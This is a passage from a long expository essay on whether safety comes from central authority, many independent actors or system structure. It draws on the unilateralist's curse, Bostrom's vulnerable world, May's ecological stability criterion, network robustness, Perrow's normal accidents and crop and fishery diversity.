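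The example also assumes that screeners apply the same standards in both systems. Sah and Stiglitz point out that a firm in a polyarchy has a reason to be stricter, because it knows that the other firm has already rejected some of the projects it sees and that nobody will check its approvals. In an example where a bad project loses as much as a good one gains, and screeners choose the most profitable standard, the polyarchy did better whenever bad projects outnumbered good ones. In the first version of the paper, they judged the conditions that favour polyarchy to be more plausible (Sah and Stiglitz 1984). But the firms in this model bear the losses from their own mistakes. A firm whose failures mostly harm other people has much less reason to be strict, so the result is weakest where spillovers are large.

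Some arrangements fall between the two extremes. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, studied committees that approve a project when at least *k* of their *n* members do. With the same screeners as before, and good and bad projects equally common, a three-member committee deciding by majority beats both the hierarchy and the polyarchy when a bad project costs between about 0.2 and 2. But it requires three evaluations of every project, which may cancel the advantage if evaluations are expensive.

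The hierarchy protects against bad decisions by requiring several approvals, and this can be done without one office commanding the rest. Madison's two chambers work like a hierarchy because both must pass a bill. Someone who fears rash decisions could therefore ask for more vetoes without asking for a single ruler. But the vetoes must bind everyone able to act, and a veto in one country does not stop anyone in another.

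### The unilateralist's curse

A polyarchy becomes more likely to approve a bad project as it gains members. In a 2016 paper, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called a version of this problem the unilateralist's curse. If each of *n* independent actors has a 1% chance of wrongly taking some harmful step, the chance that at least one takes it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 5% for five actors and 63% for a hundred.

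None of the actors needs to be malicious. In one of the paper's examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery could help others build defences, but it could also help them build a weapon. Most of the scientists think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. Everyone's estimate of the benefits contains some error, and the person with the most optimistic estimate decides for the group. In a larger group, the most optimistic estimate is likely to be further from the truth.

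Independence therefore increases the risk here, although it makes backups safer. Three scientists who make errors independently are more dangerous than one, because a single mistake by any of them is enough to cause harm. If all hundred actors in the calculation reasoned identically and made the same mistakes, the risk would stay at 1%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a principle of conformity, which discourages people in this position from acting on their own judgement alone. They might discuss and decide together, or defer to a vote or an institution. Failing that, each could consider that others with similar information have held back, much as Sah and Stiglitz's firms allow for the other firm's rejections. A group can do any of these things without a ruler, as long as its members care about the common good and realise that others face the same choice.

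Giving everyone a veto would cause the opposite problem. If each of a hundred people has an independent 1% chance of blocking a good project, the group loses about 63% of its good projects.

### The vulnerable world and the singleton

Discussion and deference do not restrain people who want to cause harm. Bostrom addressed that problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (helpful inventions) or grey (inventions with mixed effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

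Nuclear weapons were not a black ball, partly because making one takes scarce materials and large facilities, but physicists could not have known this before doing the work. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through metal placed between two sheets of glass. Governments could hardly have banned glass, metal and electricity, and among billions of people at least a few would have used the method.

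Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things almost everyone condemns, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that some would act destructively. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

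Bostrom doubts that restricting technology or changing people's motives would be enough, which leaves two responses. One is preventive policing so thorough that almost nobody could build a forbidden device unnoticed. He illustrates it with a world in which everyone wears a tag that constantly transmits video and sound to monitoring stations. The other is effective global governance. A single country that refused to police its own people would endanger everyone, and states may themselves be the danger, for example if a new weapon rewards whoever strikes first.

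Governance of that strength would come close to a singleton. In an earlier essay, *What is a Singleton?* (2006), Bostrom describes a singleton as able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to control major features of its territory, such as taxation. It could be a democratic world government or a dictatorship, and it could leave most decisions to smaller bodies. The argument for a singleton combines the other arguments for central authority. A singleton could tax spillovers anywhere in the world, force the laggard to raise his dyke, and forbid an act that would otherwise need only one willing person. It could also end wars and arms races between states, because no state could challenge it.

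The image of the urn makes a black ball easy to imagine but gives no estimate of how likely one is. Central authority may also need to cover only a single danger. International inspectors can track uranium without recording everybody's conversations, although this works only when a dangerous technology depends on something scarce.

A more serious objection is that a centre strong enough to stop every harmful act can also commit the worst ones. Bostrom acknowledges that the surveillance he describes could help a tyrant. Suppose that a hundred independent actors create a 63% chance of a disaster, and that a centre would remove this risk but has a 5% chance of becoming a tyranny. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the centre is the better bet. But people can often recover from a disaster that leaves other governments standing, and the power to defeat any threat to its supremacy would protect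 a tyrannical singleton as well as a good one. Raaj Sah also argued in later work that centralised societies have more variable results, and a singleton would apply its worst decisions to everyone.

A defender could reply that a singleton might contain Madison's checks. Those checks would have to be strong enough to stop its rulers from abusing their power, yet weak enough to let them act in time against a black ball. Rivals outside a country also restrain its rulers in a way that checks inside it may not. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that totalitarian regimes have lost confidence partly because their leaders could see freer countries doing better, and that the rulers of a totalitarian world government would have no such countries to compare themselves with.

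## The case that structure matters more than the number of centres

A hundred firms can fail together if they all depend on one supplier, while a single firm can space its factories so that a fire in one doesn't spread to the rest. Such cases support the view that safety depends less on how many people are in charge than on how a system's parts are connected. Much of the argument for this view is mathematical, so its strength depends largely on whether real systems meet its assumptions.

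### Two watchmakers

Herbert Simon, a theorist of organisations who later won the Nobel prize in economics, told a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning and interrupting them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable modules of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger module, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the module he is working on.

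Suppose the phone has a 1% chance of ringing each time either man adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch in one go with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 times in 100,000. Hora has to complete 111 modules per watch, but he finishes each in one go with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 times in 100. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch. To simplify, he counted only five parts' work for each of Hora's attempts, although most attempts run to all ten. An exact count gives about 2.3 million steps per watch for Tempus and 1,170 for Hora, a ratio of nearly 2,000.

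Hora's advantage depends on how often the phone rings. Without interruptions, Hora would need 1,110 steps and Tempus 1,000, because Hora has to join modules as well as parts. If the phone rang only once in 10,000 steps, Tempus would still be slightly faster.

Each workshop has one man in charge, so the number of decision centres explains none of the difference. Simon calls Hora's design a hierarchy, meaning only that it consists of parts within parts. Unlike a hierarchy of offices, it does not need a boss.

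Modules can also slow the spread of a disturbance. Simon imagines a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, fairly good insulation between its rooms, and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within a room even out in a few hours, but the rooms take days to reach the same temperature. Each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others over a few hours, and over several days the others affect it only through their average temperatures. Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. The inner walls delay the spread of heat but don't stop it, and in a real emergency such a delay would help only if someone used the time to fix the cause.

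Simon suggested that the same reasoning might explain why Alexander the Great's empire broke into some of the large states that had composed it rather than crumbling completely. He called this a fancy and left it to historians to judge. The parable is about recovery, since Hora loses less work and rebuilds it sooner. It gives no reason to think his finished watches are more reliable than those of Tempus.

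### May's limit on complexity

In the 1950s, many ecologists believed that complex communities were more stable than simple ones. *The feasibility of equilibria in large ecosystems* traces this belief partly to Robert MacArthur, who argued that stability increases with the number of paths energy can take up a food web. For example, a fox that eats five kinds of prey can survive the loss of one. Charles Elton added that mathematical models with only one predator and one prey fluctuate conspicuously.

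In 1972 Robert May, a physicist who had turned to ecology, examined model communities in which chance decides who affects whom. The result depends on four quantities:

- *S*, the number of species
- *C*, the connectance, which is the share of possible links between species that actually exist
- *σ*, the interaction strength, which is the typical size of one species' effect on another (in May's model, an effect is as likely to be harmful as helpful)
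- *d*, the self-regulation, which is the rate at which a disturbed species would return to its usual numbers if no other species affected it.

May found that a large community almost certainly recovers from a small disturbance if *σ*√(*SC*) is less than *d*, and almost certainly does not if it is greater.

The square root comes from the way random effects add up. Self-regulation pulls a disturbed species back towards its usual numbers at rate *d*, while about *SC* other species push it, some up and some down. These pushes partly cancel, just as the numbers of heads and tails in 100 coin tosses typically differ by only about ten. The combined push is therefore about *σ* times the square root of *SC*. If it exceeds *d*, the disturbance grows as it passes from species to species.

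The formal argument uses eigenvalues, which give the rates at which different patterns of disturbance grow or fade. As Baron (2026) explains in *Random matrix theory*, the eigenvalues of a large random matrix fill a disc evenly. In May's model the disc is centred at −*d* and has a radius of *σ*√(*SC*). Disturbances fade as long as the whole disc lies below zero, but once the radius exceeds *d*, part of the disc crosses zero and some disturbances grow.

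In May's result, a large number of species does not by itself cause instability, although the result is often summarised as "complexity causes instability". *SC* is roughly the number of other species that affect each one. If that number is 20, *σ* is 0.2 and *d* is 1, then *σ*√(*SC*) is about 0.89, which is less than *d*, so the formula predicts stability for 100 species or for 100,000. Adding species can cause instability when it also gives each species more links, as it does if *C* stays the same. The result applies only to small disturbances, so it cannot be used to predict what would happen after a drought that killed half the plants.

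### The direction of the links

Real species affect one another in more definite patterns than the random links in May's model. *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (Allesina and Tang, 2011) kept the typical strength of the effects the same and changed only how they were paired. The table gives the size at which a community stops being stable when *σ* is 0.5, *C* is 0.1 and *d* is 1.

| Links between species | What a rise in one species does to it through the other | Limit on number of species |
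|---|---|---|
| Random | Raises it or lowers it, equally often | about 40 |
| Predator and prey | Brings it back down | about 304 |
| Mixture of competition and mutual help | Pushes it further up | about 15 |

If hares multiply, lynxes have more to eat and multiply too, which brings the hares back down. Each such pair adds to the community's self-regulation. Competition amplifies a rise, because a growing species depresses its competitor and so has more food for itself. Two species that help each other also amplify any rise. Predator-prey pairing raises the limit on *σ*√(*SC*) from *d* to about 2.75*d*. Because *S* is under a square root, the community can be about 7.6 (2.75²) times as large.

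The three communities contain effects of the same typical size, and on average as many helpful as harmful ones, yet the largest limit is about twenty times the smallest. This is some of the best theoretical evidence that arrangement can outweigh number. But natural arrangements are not necessarily safe. Allesina and Tang found that the layout of real food webs made their simulated communities less stable, although ecologists had generally believed that it adds to stability. With another set of values, the limit fell from 745 species to 295 when they used a standard model of who eats whom. The published version, Allesina and Tang (2012), adds that predator-prey communities can be stable at any size if the two effects in each pair are closely enough matched.

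### The dispute over May's result

Chen, Wang and Liu (2023), in *Stability of Ecological Systems*, argue that May's formula has remained influential because it leads researchers to look for the features that keep real ecosystems stable, rather than because it proves that ecosystems must be unstable. Their review reports that movement of animals between local ecosystems can stabilise them, while delays between a change and its effects tend to destabilise them. When interactions are random, communities in which a few species have far more links than the rest are less stable than those with evenly spread links.

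Some ecologists doubt that the formula applies to real communities. *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems* argues that the formula wrongly treats the strengths of all interactions as independent draws from one distribution. In the food webs the paper covers, a predator's effect on its prey was related to the prey's effect on the predator, and many interactions were weak while few were strong. The formula, which ignores both patterns, could not predict which webs were stable.

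Mazzarisi and Smerlak (2024), in *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems*, go further and describe random communities that become more stable as they gain species. In their model, all species compete. Complexity is stabilising if a species' losses to competition rise faster with its numbers than its own growth does, and destabilising, as May found, if growth rises faster. In their main example, a species that exceeds its usual numbers loses more to competition than it gains in growth, so it falls back. Adding species makes each one scarcer, which weakens its effect on any other, but the pull back to its usual numbers stays as strong. The result holds only for some kinds of competition, and in a common class of models they also describe, adding species is always destabilising.

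Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, analyses particular communities instead of random matrices. Thorne looks for a measure of total disturbance that always shrinks, which would prove that a community is stable. The simplest version splits the effects within each predator-prey pair into an equal and opposite exchange and a leftover imbalance. However strong the exchanges are, only the imbalances can cause instability, and only if together they exceed the weakest self-regulation of any species. By this test, a large community with well-balanced pairs may be stable while a small one with lopsided pairs is not. Thorne argues that this counters May's broad conclusion but reframes his result "rather than negating" it, and offers no measurements of real communities.

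These objections rule out the general claim that larger or more connected systems are less stable. They do not support the older belief that complexity protects a system, because in each of them stability depends on the form of the interactions. That supports the third view but makes it harder to apply, because judging whether a real system is safe requires measuring its links. Allesina and Tang point out that their criteria apply to any system of differential equations at an equilibrium, which might include an economy. But *C* and *σ* are fixed in these models, while a firm that sees a customer getting into difficulty can demand payment in advance or stop supplying it.

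### Do modules contain damage?

A 2017 experiment tested modularity on springtails, tiny arthropods that live in soil. Hundreds of them lived in a network of patches, grouped into modules, and could move freely along the links. The researchers sharply reduced the population of one patch and used image recognition to track the population across the network before and after. *Effects of network modularity on the spread of perturbation impact in experimental metapopulations* (Gilarranz et al., 2017) reports that in highly modular networks the damage stayed within the module where it began.

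Patches outside the module might have escaped the damage only because they were further away. *Networks on the workbench*, a conference summary of the early results by Gilarranz, Rayfield and colleagues (2014), therefore compares patches that were the same number of links from the damaged one. Patches in the damaged patch's module had fewer animals than patches outside it.

Although modularity contained the damage, Gilarranz found in a computer model of the same system that more modular networks supported fewer animals when nothing disturbed them. Even a small local disturbance was enough to reverse this. *The Importance of Being Modular* (Sales-Pardo, 2017), a commentary on the experiment, describes the same trade-off, which resembles Hora's extra 110 steps. The evidence for this drawback is weaker than the evidence for containment because it comes from the model. The 2014 summary reported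 no fall in numbers as modularity increased.

May had already suggested that communities would be more stable if their interactions came in blocks. In an example with 12 species, almost none of the random communities were stable, but 35% were stable when the species formed three separate blocks of four. In *Modularity and stability in ecological communities*, Grilli, Rogers and Allesina (2016) tested the idea on model communities of 1,000 species, comparing random interactions with interactions arranged in two groups, or modules. Modules increased stability only moderately, and only when the groups were of similar size and the species harmed one another on average. In other cases they made no difference or reduced stability. In simulated food webs the benefit almost disappeared.

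May's formula suggests why the benefit is so fragile. If two equal groups replace the links between them with new links inside the groups, each group has half as many species but twice the connectance, so *SC* stays the same. If one group has 750 species and the other 250, *SC* in the larger group rises by a fifth, which makes it less stable. *SC* was also unchanged in May's 12-species example. His blocks probably did better because they were small, and the threshold is sharp only for large communities.

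The springtail experiment and the work of Grilli and colleagues are compatible because they measured different things. The experiment tested whether heavy damage in one place spreads to others. The mathematical study examined whether a whole community returns to equilibrium after a slight disturbance. So the case for modules is good when the danger is local damage that spreads along links, but much weaker for stability in general. Modules also don't protect against a failure that affects all of them at once, such as a poison in the food of every springtail patch.

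### Networks with hubs

Some networks that are hard to damage by accident are easy to damage on purpose. In *Error and Attack Tolerance of Complex Networks* (2000), the physicists Réka Albert, Hawoong Jeong and Albert-László Barabási simulated networks whose nodes all had similar numbers of links, and networks in which most nodes had a few links and a small number of hubs had many.

The researchers removed nodes from each network and measured the average number of steps between those that remained. In the network with hubs, removing 5% of the nodes at random made almost no difference, because a random choice usually picks a node with few links. Removing the 5% with the most links doubled the average number of steps. In the network without hubs, choosing nodes by number of links rather than at random made little difference. On a map of the internet, removing 2.5% of the nodes at random had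 no noticeable effect, but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled the average number of steps.

A network can therefore depend on a few nodes even if none of them can command the others. Baran's mesh withstood targeted attacks partly because it had no hubs. A network with hubs can survive random breakdowns just as well, and it connects its nodes by short paths while using few links. Hubs may also make defence easier, because guarding a few nodes protects most of the traffic, provided the defenders know which nodes matter.

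The number of links is not always a good guide to which nodes matter. John Doyle and colleagues argued in 2005 that engineers usually put the internet routers with the most links near the edge of the network, where each serves many local customers, and build the core from faster routers with fewer links. An attacker who destroyed the router with the most links would cut off its local customers but might leave the rest of the internet working. Albert, Jeong and Barabási's result holds for the networks they simulated, but they may have exaggerated the danger to the physical internet.

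### Perrow's dilemma

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that whether central or local control is better for operating a dangerous system depends on how tightly coupled the system is and how complex its interactions are. Coupling is tight when one step follows another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that the operators did not expect and may not be able to see.

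Perrow's leading example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

Perrow thought a tightly coupled system needed central control, with staff carrying out rehearsed orders at once, because there is no time for discussion. In a complex system, people at the centre can't write orders for failures nobody has foreseen, so the people on the spot need the freedom to investigate and improvise.

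| | Simple, predictable interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Loose coupling | Post office: either will do | University: local discretion |
| Tight coupling | Dam: central control | Nuclear plant: needs both |

Perrow did not think an organisation could demand instant obedience and encourage improvisation at the same time. He concluded that serious accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems were bound to happen eventually, however good the staff. He recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons. He also warned that safety devices can add to the complexity that causes accidents. The AWS outage of October 2025 fits this warning, because the three copies of the program that AWS ran for safety interfered with one another.

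Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other researchers at Berkeley replied that some organisations already did what Perrow thought impossible. They studied US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, and called them high-reliability organisations. On a carrier, officers gave orders through a strict chain of command in quiet periods. When aircraft were landing every minute or so, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, regardless of rank, and even the most junior sailor on deck could stop a landing that looked unsafe. The psychologist Karl Weick explained that this could work because long training and shared habits gave everyone the same assumptions, so those at the centre could trust others to act without orders.

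The carriers are good evidence that one organisation can switch between central and local control, but weaker evidence that switching prevents the accidents Perrow had in mind. The researchers chose organisations with good records and did not compare them with similar ones that had failed. A carrier also has some slack, because a pilot who misses the deck can usually fly round and try again.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. He had expected the record to favour the high-reliability researchers, but found a long series of near-accidents. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin set off the wrong alarm, which sent pilots to their nuclear-armed fighters.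 An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them taking off.

None of these incidents led to an accidental nuclear explosion or war, so each side can cite the same record as support. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute, because he gave no precise way to measure coupling or complexity. If a dangerous plant runs for decades without an accident, his defenders can say its coupling was looser than it looked.

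It is easier to escape the dilemma by changing the system's design than by changing its chain of command. Engineers can add slack, for example by placing a large tank of water above a reactor so that the water can cool the core without pumps. Operators then have hours instead of minutes to find out what has gone wrong and consult people outside the control room.

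## Do many different units fail separately or together? The evidence from ecosystems and crops

Barriers between the parts of a system can stop damage from spreading, but they can't protect a meadow from drought, which affects every plant directly. Variety may help, because if some species cope with dry soil better than others, the meadow as a whole can keep growing. When the parts of a system vary differently, their total is steadier. Ecologists call this the portfolio effect, after the advice to investors to hold many different assets.

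### The arithmetic of averaging

Suppose a village has ten equal fields, and each field's harvest varies by the same amount from year to year. If the harvests vary independently, good ones offset bad ones and the village's total is fairly steady. If every field depends on the same rain, they all do badly in the same years, so there are no good harvests to offset the bad ones.

The correlation between two harvests, *ρ*, is 1 if they rise and fall exactly in step, 0 if they have no tendency to move together, and negative if one tends to rise when the other falls. For *n* equal units with the same correlation between every pair, the standard deviation of their average (the typical size of its swings) is that of a single unit multiplied by

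√((1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*).

| Correlation between units | Swings with ten units (one unit = 1) | Swings with a thousand units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The formula comes from adding up variances, which are squared standard deviations. The variance of a total has one term for each unit and two for each pair of units. Ten fields have 10 individual terms and 90 from pairs, so the pairs soon matter more than the individual fields. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand fields together are only about as steady as two independent ones. Adding units therefore helps only to the extent that they respond differently.

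The formula describes the average harvest across all the fields, so a farmer who owns only one doesn't benefit from the averaging unless the village shares its grain. The formula also depends on the correlation between harvests, which people usually estimate from ordinary years. Ten fields at different altitudes might have almost unrelated harvests for decades until locusts strip them all in one week, much as banks with similar portfolios can all lose money in the same crash.

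### The Minnesota drought and the dispute over it

In 1987 and 1988, Minnesota had its worst drought in 50 years, partway through an 11-year study of its grasslands. Tilman and Downing (1994), in *Biodiversity and stability in grasslands*, used the drought to compare more than 200 plots with different numbers of plant species. Plots that had more species before the drought kept more of their growth. The first few species made the most difference, and later ones added less.

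Other ecologists challenged the result because the researchers had not set the number of species directly. The plots differed mainly because they had received different amounts of nitrogen fertiliser, which tends to reduce the number of species. The ecologist Michael Huston argued in 1997 that the fertiliser was a "hidden treatment". It had also changed which species grew in each plot and how short of water they were, so the species-poor plots might have suffered from those changes rather than from having few species. Tilman and Downing had allowed for nitrogen and species composition in their statistics, and the effect remained. The objection was still reasonable, because such adjustments work only if researchers have measured the right things.

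Daniel Doak and colleagues raised a different objection in 1998, that a plot with many species could be steadier through averaging alone, even if the species didn't affect one another. The cause makes little difference to a farmer who wants a steady supply of hay, but it matters when applying the result to other systems, because averaging works for anything whose parts vary separately, while competition for water and light is particular to plants.

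The best reply to Huston was an experiment that set the number of species directly. At Cedar Creek in Minnesota, researchers sowed plots nine metres square with between 1 and 16 species, chosen at random. *Biodiversity and Ecosystem Functioning* (Tilman, Isbell and Cowles, 2014) reports that over ten years, plots with more species had more stable total growth, although their individual species were less stable. Robert May, whose criterion had made complexity look dangerous, had suggested in 1974 that both could be true at once.

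Higher growth explained more of the diverse plots' greater stability than averaging did. Tilman and colleagues measure stability as average growth divided by its standard deviation, so a plot that grows twice as much with swings of the same size counts as twice as stable. By the thirteenth year, the 16-species plots were growing more than three times as much above ground as single-species plots. A herd that needs a fixed amount of grass each year is safer whether the stability comes from averaging or higher growth, but the result supports the portfolio effect less strongly than it first appears to.

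David Tilman led much of this research, so this account of the dispute comes from one side. Some evidence from elsewhere suggests that the number of species matters less. *Recent advances in understanding grasslands* (Stevens, 2018) describes a study of 2,671 species in 300 German plots. Stability there came mainly from asynchrony, meaning that some species grew more when others grew less, rather than from diversity alone. We would expect this from the formula.

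### Resistance without faster recovery

In *Biodiversity Increases the Resistance of Ecosystem Productivity to Climate Extremes*, Isbell, Craven and colleagues (2015) pooled 46 experiments that had directly set the number of grassland species. During unusually wet or dry periods, growth changed by about 50% in plots with one or two species and by about 25% in plots with 16 to 32.

Diversity had no detectable effect on recovery. A year after each event, growth had often returned to normal or overshot it, whether a plot had few species or many. A difference in recovery is hard to detect when nearly every plot recovers within a year, so diversity may still help grassland recover from worse damage.

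Isbell and colleagues defined resistance as normal growth divided by the change in growth during the event, and recovery as that change divided by the gap that remained a year later. Suppose a meadow normally grows 400 grams per square metre, drops to 300 in a drought and reaches 380 the following year. Its resistance is 400 ÷ 100, or 4, and its recovery is 100 ÷ 20, or 5. If it instead grew 500 grams in a wet year, its resistance would also be 4, because the measure ignores the direction of the change. Diverse plots may therefore score higher partly because they gain less from rain, which most farmers would not count as safety.

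Experimental plots also differ from natural grassland, where nobody chooses the species. In *Multiple Community Properties Drive Ecosystem Resistance and Resilience to Extreme Climate Events*, Ajowele, Darst and colleagues (2026) applied the same measures to nearly 40 years of records from natural and restored prairie in Minnesota, Michigan and Kansas. They counted a year as extreme if years that wet or dry are expected about once a decade, which gave 22 wet events and 6 dry ones.

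Plots with more species resisted dry events better, as in the experiments. In wet events, the number of species made no clear difference, but resistance was higher where the plot's usual dominant species made up more of the vegetation. In unfertilised plots, recovery from dry events was better where species were more equal in abundance. One of the analyses linked having more species to slower recovery from drought.

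These results are fragile. There were only six dry events, and the link between species number and drought resistance was barely statistically significant. Ajowele and colleagues' model of fertiliser's effects also explained very little of the variation in resistance and recovery. Still, natural grassland did show the drought effect that Tilman and Downing had reported, but not a general advantage for diversity.

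### Where the drought effect appears

In *Biodiversity effects under climate extremes intensify with aridity in grasslands*, Sasaki, Hoss and colleagues (2026) asked where mixtures of species help most in extreme weather. They combined 51 grassland and 24 forest experiments, which had run for 2 to 23 years. For each experiment, they compared growth in the plots with the most species to what the same species would have produced if grown separately.

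In drier grasslands, the benefit of mixing species increased with the length of the year's longest dry spell. The extra growth came from complementarity, in which species use different resources, such as water from different depths, or help one another. In wetter grasslands, long dry spells weakened complementarity, and growth in mixtures depended more on a few productive species. Sasaki and colleagues found no such pattern in forests or during extreme heat.

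The forest result could change with more data. There were fewer than half as many forest experiments as grassland ones, many recorded growth only every few years, and trees may show the effects of a drought long after it ends. In grasslands, the pattern appeared when drought was measured by the length of the dry spell, but not when it was measured more broadly by the balance between rainfall and evaporation. The study also measured how much more mixtures grew than single species, rather than how steady their growth was. A mixture could keep a large advantage through a drought in which both lost most of their growth.

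### Two species did better than five

Kunze and colleagues measured stability more directly in their experiment on five species of diatom. They recorded how warming changed the growth of each species on its own. They then predicted how a mixture would respond by weighting each species' change by its share of an undisturbed mixture, and compared the prediction with the mixture's actual response.

Suppose that warming cuts one species' growth by 40% and another's by 10%. If each makes up half of a mixture, the expected loss is 25%. If the mixture loses only 15%, mixing has had a stabilising effect. But the hardier species would have lost only 10% on its own, so a grower who knew that warming was coming should have planted only that species. A positive effect in this study means that a mixture did better than the average of its species, but not necessarily better than the best of them.

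The researchers tested all ten pairs of species, all five groups of four, and the full set of five, with three flasks of each combination for every temperature treatment. The steady warming went from 17°C to 23°C, and the daily swings were 3°C in each direction. The average effect of mixing was clearly positive, but it was largest for pairs, and under steady warming it became negative in the mixtures with more species.

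Kunze and colleagues suggest that a larger mixture is more likely to include a fast grower that tolerates heat poorly. The choice of species often mattered more than their number. Species that preferred warm water made mixtures more stable during steady warming, but mostly made them less stable when the temperature fluctuated. The best mixture therefore depends on the shock, and the case for diversity is strongest when nobody can predict which shock will come.

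The laboratory experiment with five kinds of algae refutes the rule that each added species makes a community safer, because one well-run counterexample is enough to do so. It can't establish how many species a sea or a meadow needs.

### The salmon of Bristol Bay

Variety can exist within a single species. Sockeye salmon return from the sea to breed where they hatched, so the fish that supply the fishery in Bristol Bay, Alaska, belong to several hundred separate populations in different lakes, rivers and streams. Scientific American attributes the differences between these populations to the variety of places where the young fish develop. A dry summer that leaves too little water for salmon in a shallow stream may not harm those that breed on a lake beach. Populations that added little to the catch in one decade have become important in another.

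In a 2010 paper in *Nature*, Daniel Schindler and colleagues estimated from five decades of records that if the bay had a single salmon population, the number of salmon returning each year would be 2.2 times as variable and the fishery would have to close ten times as often.

Closures increase much more than variability because they depend on unusually bad years. If returns followed a bell curve, they would fall at least 2.2 standard deviations below average in about 1.4% of years. If the standard deviation were 2.2 times as large, the same shortfall would be only one standard deviation and would occur in about 16% of years. This is a simplified calculation, not the one Schindler and colleagues made, but it shows how a moderate reduction in variability can prevent most of the worst years.

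The populations are far from independent, though. By the formula, only about five independent populations of equal size would make the total 2.2 times as steady (2.2² is 4.84). The several hundred real populations do no better because they differ in size and share an ocean, where conditions can be good or bad for all of them at once.

Populations can also become more alike while the number of populations stays the same. *Synchronization and portfolio performance of threatened salmon* (Moore, McClure and colleagues, 2010) studied Chinook salmon in the Snake River basin of Oregon, Washington and Idaho. Over 40 years, more than 90% of these populations came to rise and fall more closely together, while the Alaskan sockeye showed no such trend. People bred more and more of the Snake River fish in hatcheries over the same period. This may have made the populations more alike, but the comparison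 cannot separate the effect of hatcheries from the effects of other human changes to the river.

The Bristol Bay salmon fishery complicates the case for dispersing control, because it depends on both hundreds of different populations and a central authority. One state agency decides when boats may fish in each part of the bay, and it closes a district if too few salmon are getting upstream to breed. This stops people from fishing out the weaker populations. The example supports the view that variety matters more than the number of decision centres.

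### The corn blight of 1970

By contrast, hundreds of thousands of American corn farmers decided for themselves what to plant in 1970, and they could choose among many competing brands of seed. Yet about 85% of the crop had the same hidden weakness.

The weakness came from a way of saving labour. To produce hybrid seed, companies plant two lines of corn in neighbouring rows and let one pollinate the other. For decades, workers pulled the pollen-carrying tassels off the seed-bearing rows so that those rows couldn't pollinate themselves. Breeders then found a kind of corn in Texas whose tassels shed no fertile pollen. A plant inherits this trait from its mother through the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus, so companies could breed it into almost any hybrid and stop paying people to remove tassels.

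The hybrids still differed in height, yield and ripening time, but most of them now had the Texas cytoplasm. This cytoplasm made plants extremely sensitive to a toxin produced by a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. The disease appeared in the South early in 1970, and wind carried the fungus's spores north during a warm, wet summer. The United States lost about 15% of its corn, worth roughly $1 billion, and some southern farmers lost nearly their whole crop.

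The blight combined contagion with a shared weakness. Spores passed from field to field, and they did so much damage because nearly every field they reached was vulnerable. Correlations calculated from the harvests of the 1960s would have shown the effects of local weather but not the shared weakness. Researchers in the Philippines had reported in 1961 that plants with the Texas cytoplasm were unusually prone to the disease, but American seed companies kept using the cytoplasm.

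Dispersed ownership does not guarantee diversity. It was reasonable for each farmer to buy good seed at a good price. But each field of the popular type gave the fungus more to feed on, and the price of seed did not include the added risk to neighbouring farms. Hayek argued that people can learn from prices that tin is scarce, but the price of seed in 1969 did not reflect the fact that most of the crop could catch the same disease.

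A ministry could have made the same mistake, or a worse one, by choosing one best hybrid for the whole country. It might instead have prevented most of the loss by limiting how much of the crop could share one cytoplasm, if it had thought to do so. The farmers' independence didn't protect them, because the uniformity came from further up the supply chain.

The recovery was quick because, as in the AWS outage, the concentration that had spread the fault also made it easier to remove. A fairly small number of companies supplied the seed, and they went back to removing tassels and grew extra seed in warmer places over the winter. Farmers harvested a record crop in 1971, helped by weather that suited the fungus less, and the Texas cytoplasm had largely disappeared from American fields within a few years.

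### From meadows to institutions

The plant experiments support the limited claim that a mixture of species that respond differently usually keeps its total growth steadier in a drought. Better experiments on plants would not remove the difficulties of applying that claim to firms or governments.

An ecosystem has no goal, and a stable one is not necessarily desirable. A lake choked with algae can be very stable and may resist every attempt to clear it. Ecologists measure total growth because it is useful and easy to weigh, but a steady total can hide losses that would matter greatly if the parts were people. In the first half of the twentieth century, an imported fungus killed several billion American chestnuts, which had been among the most common trees in the eastern United States. Oaks and other trees filled the gaps, so the forest survived while the chestnut almost vanished. A forester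 might call that recovery, but few people would call it recovery if a large part of a country's population died and was replaced.

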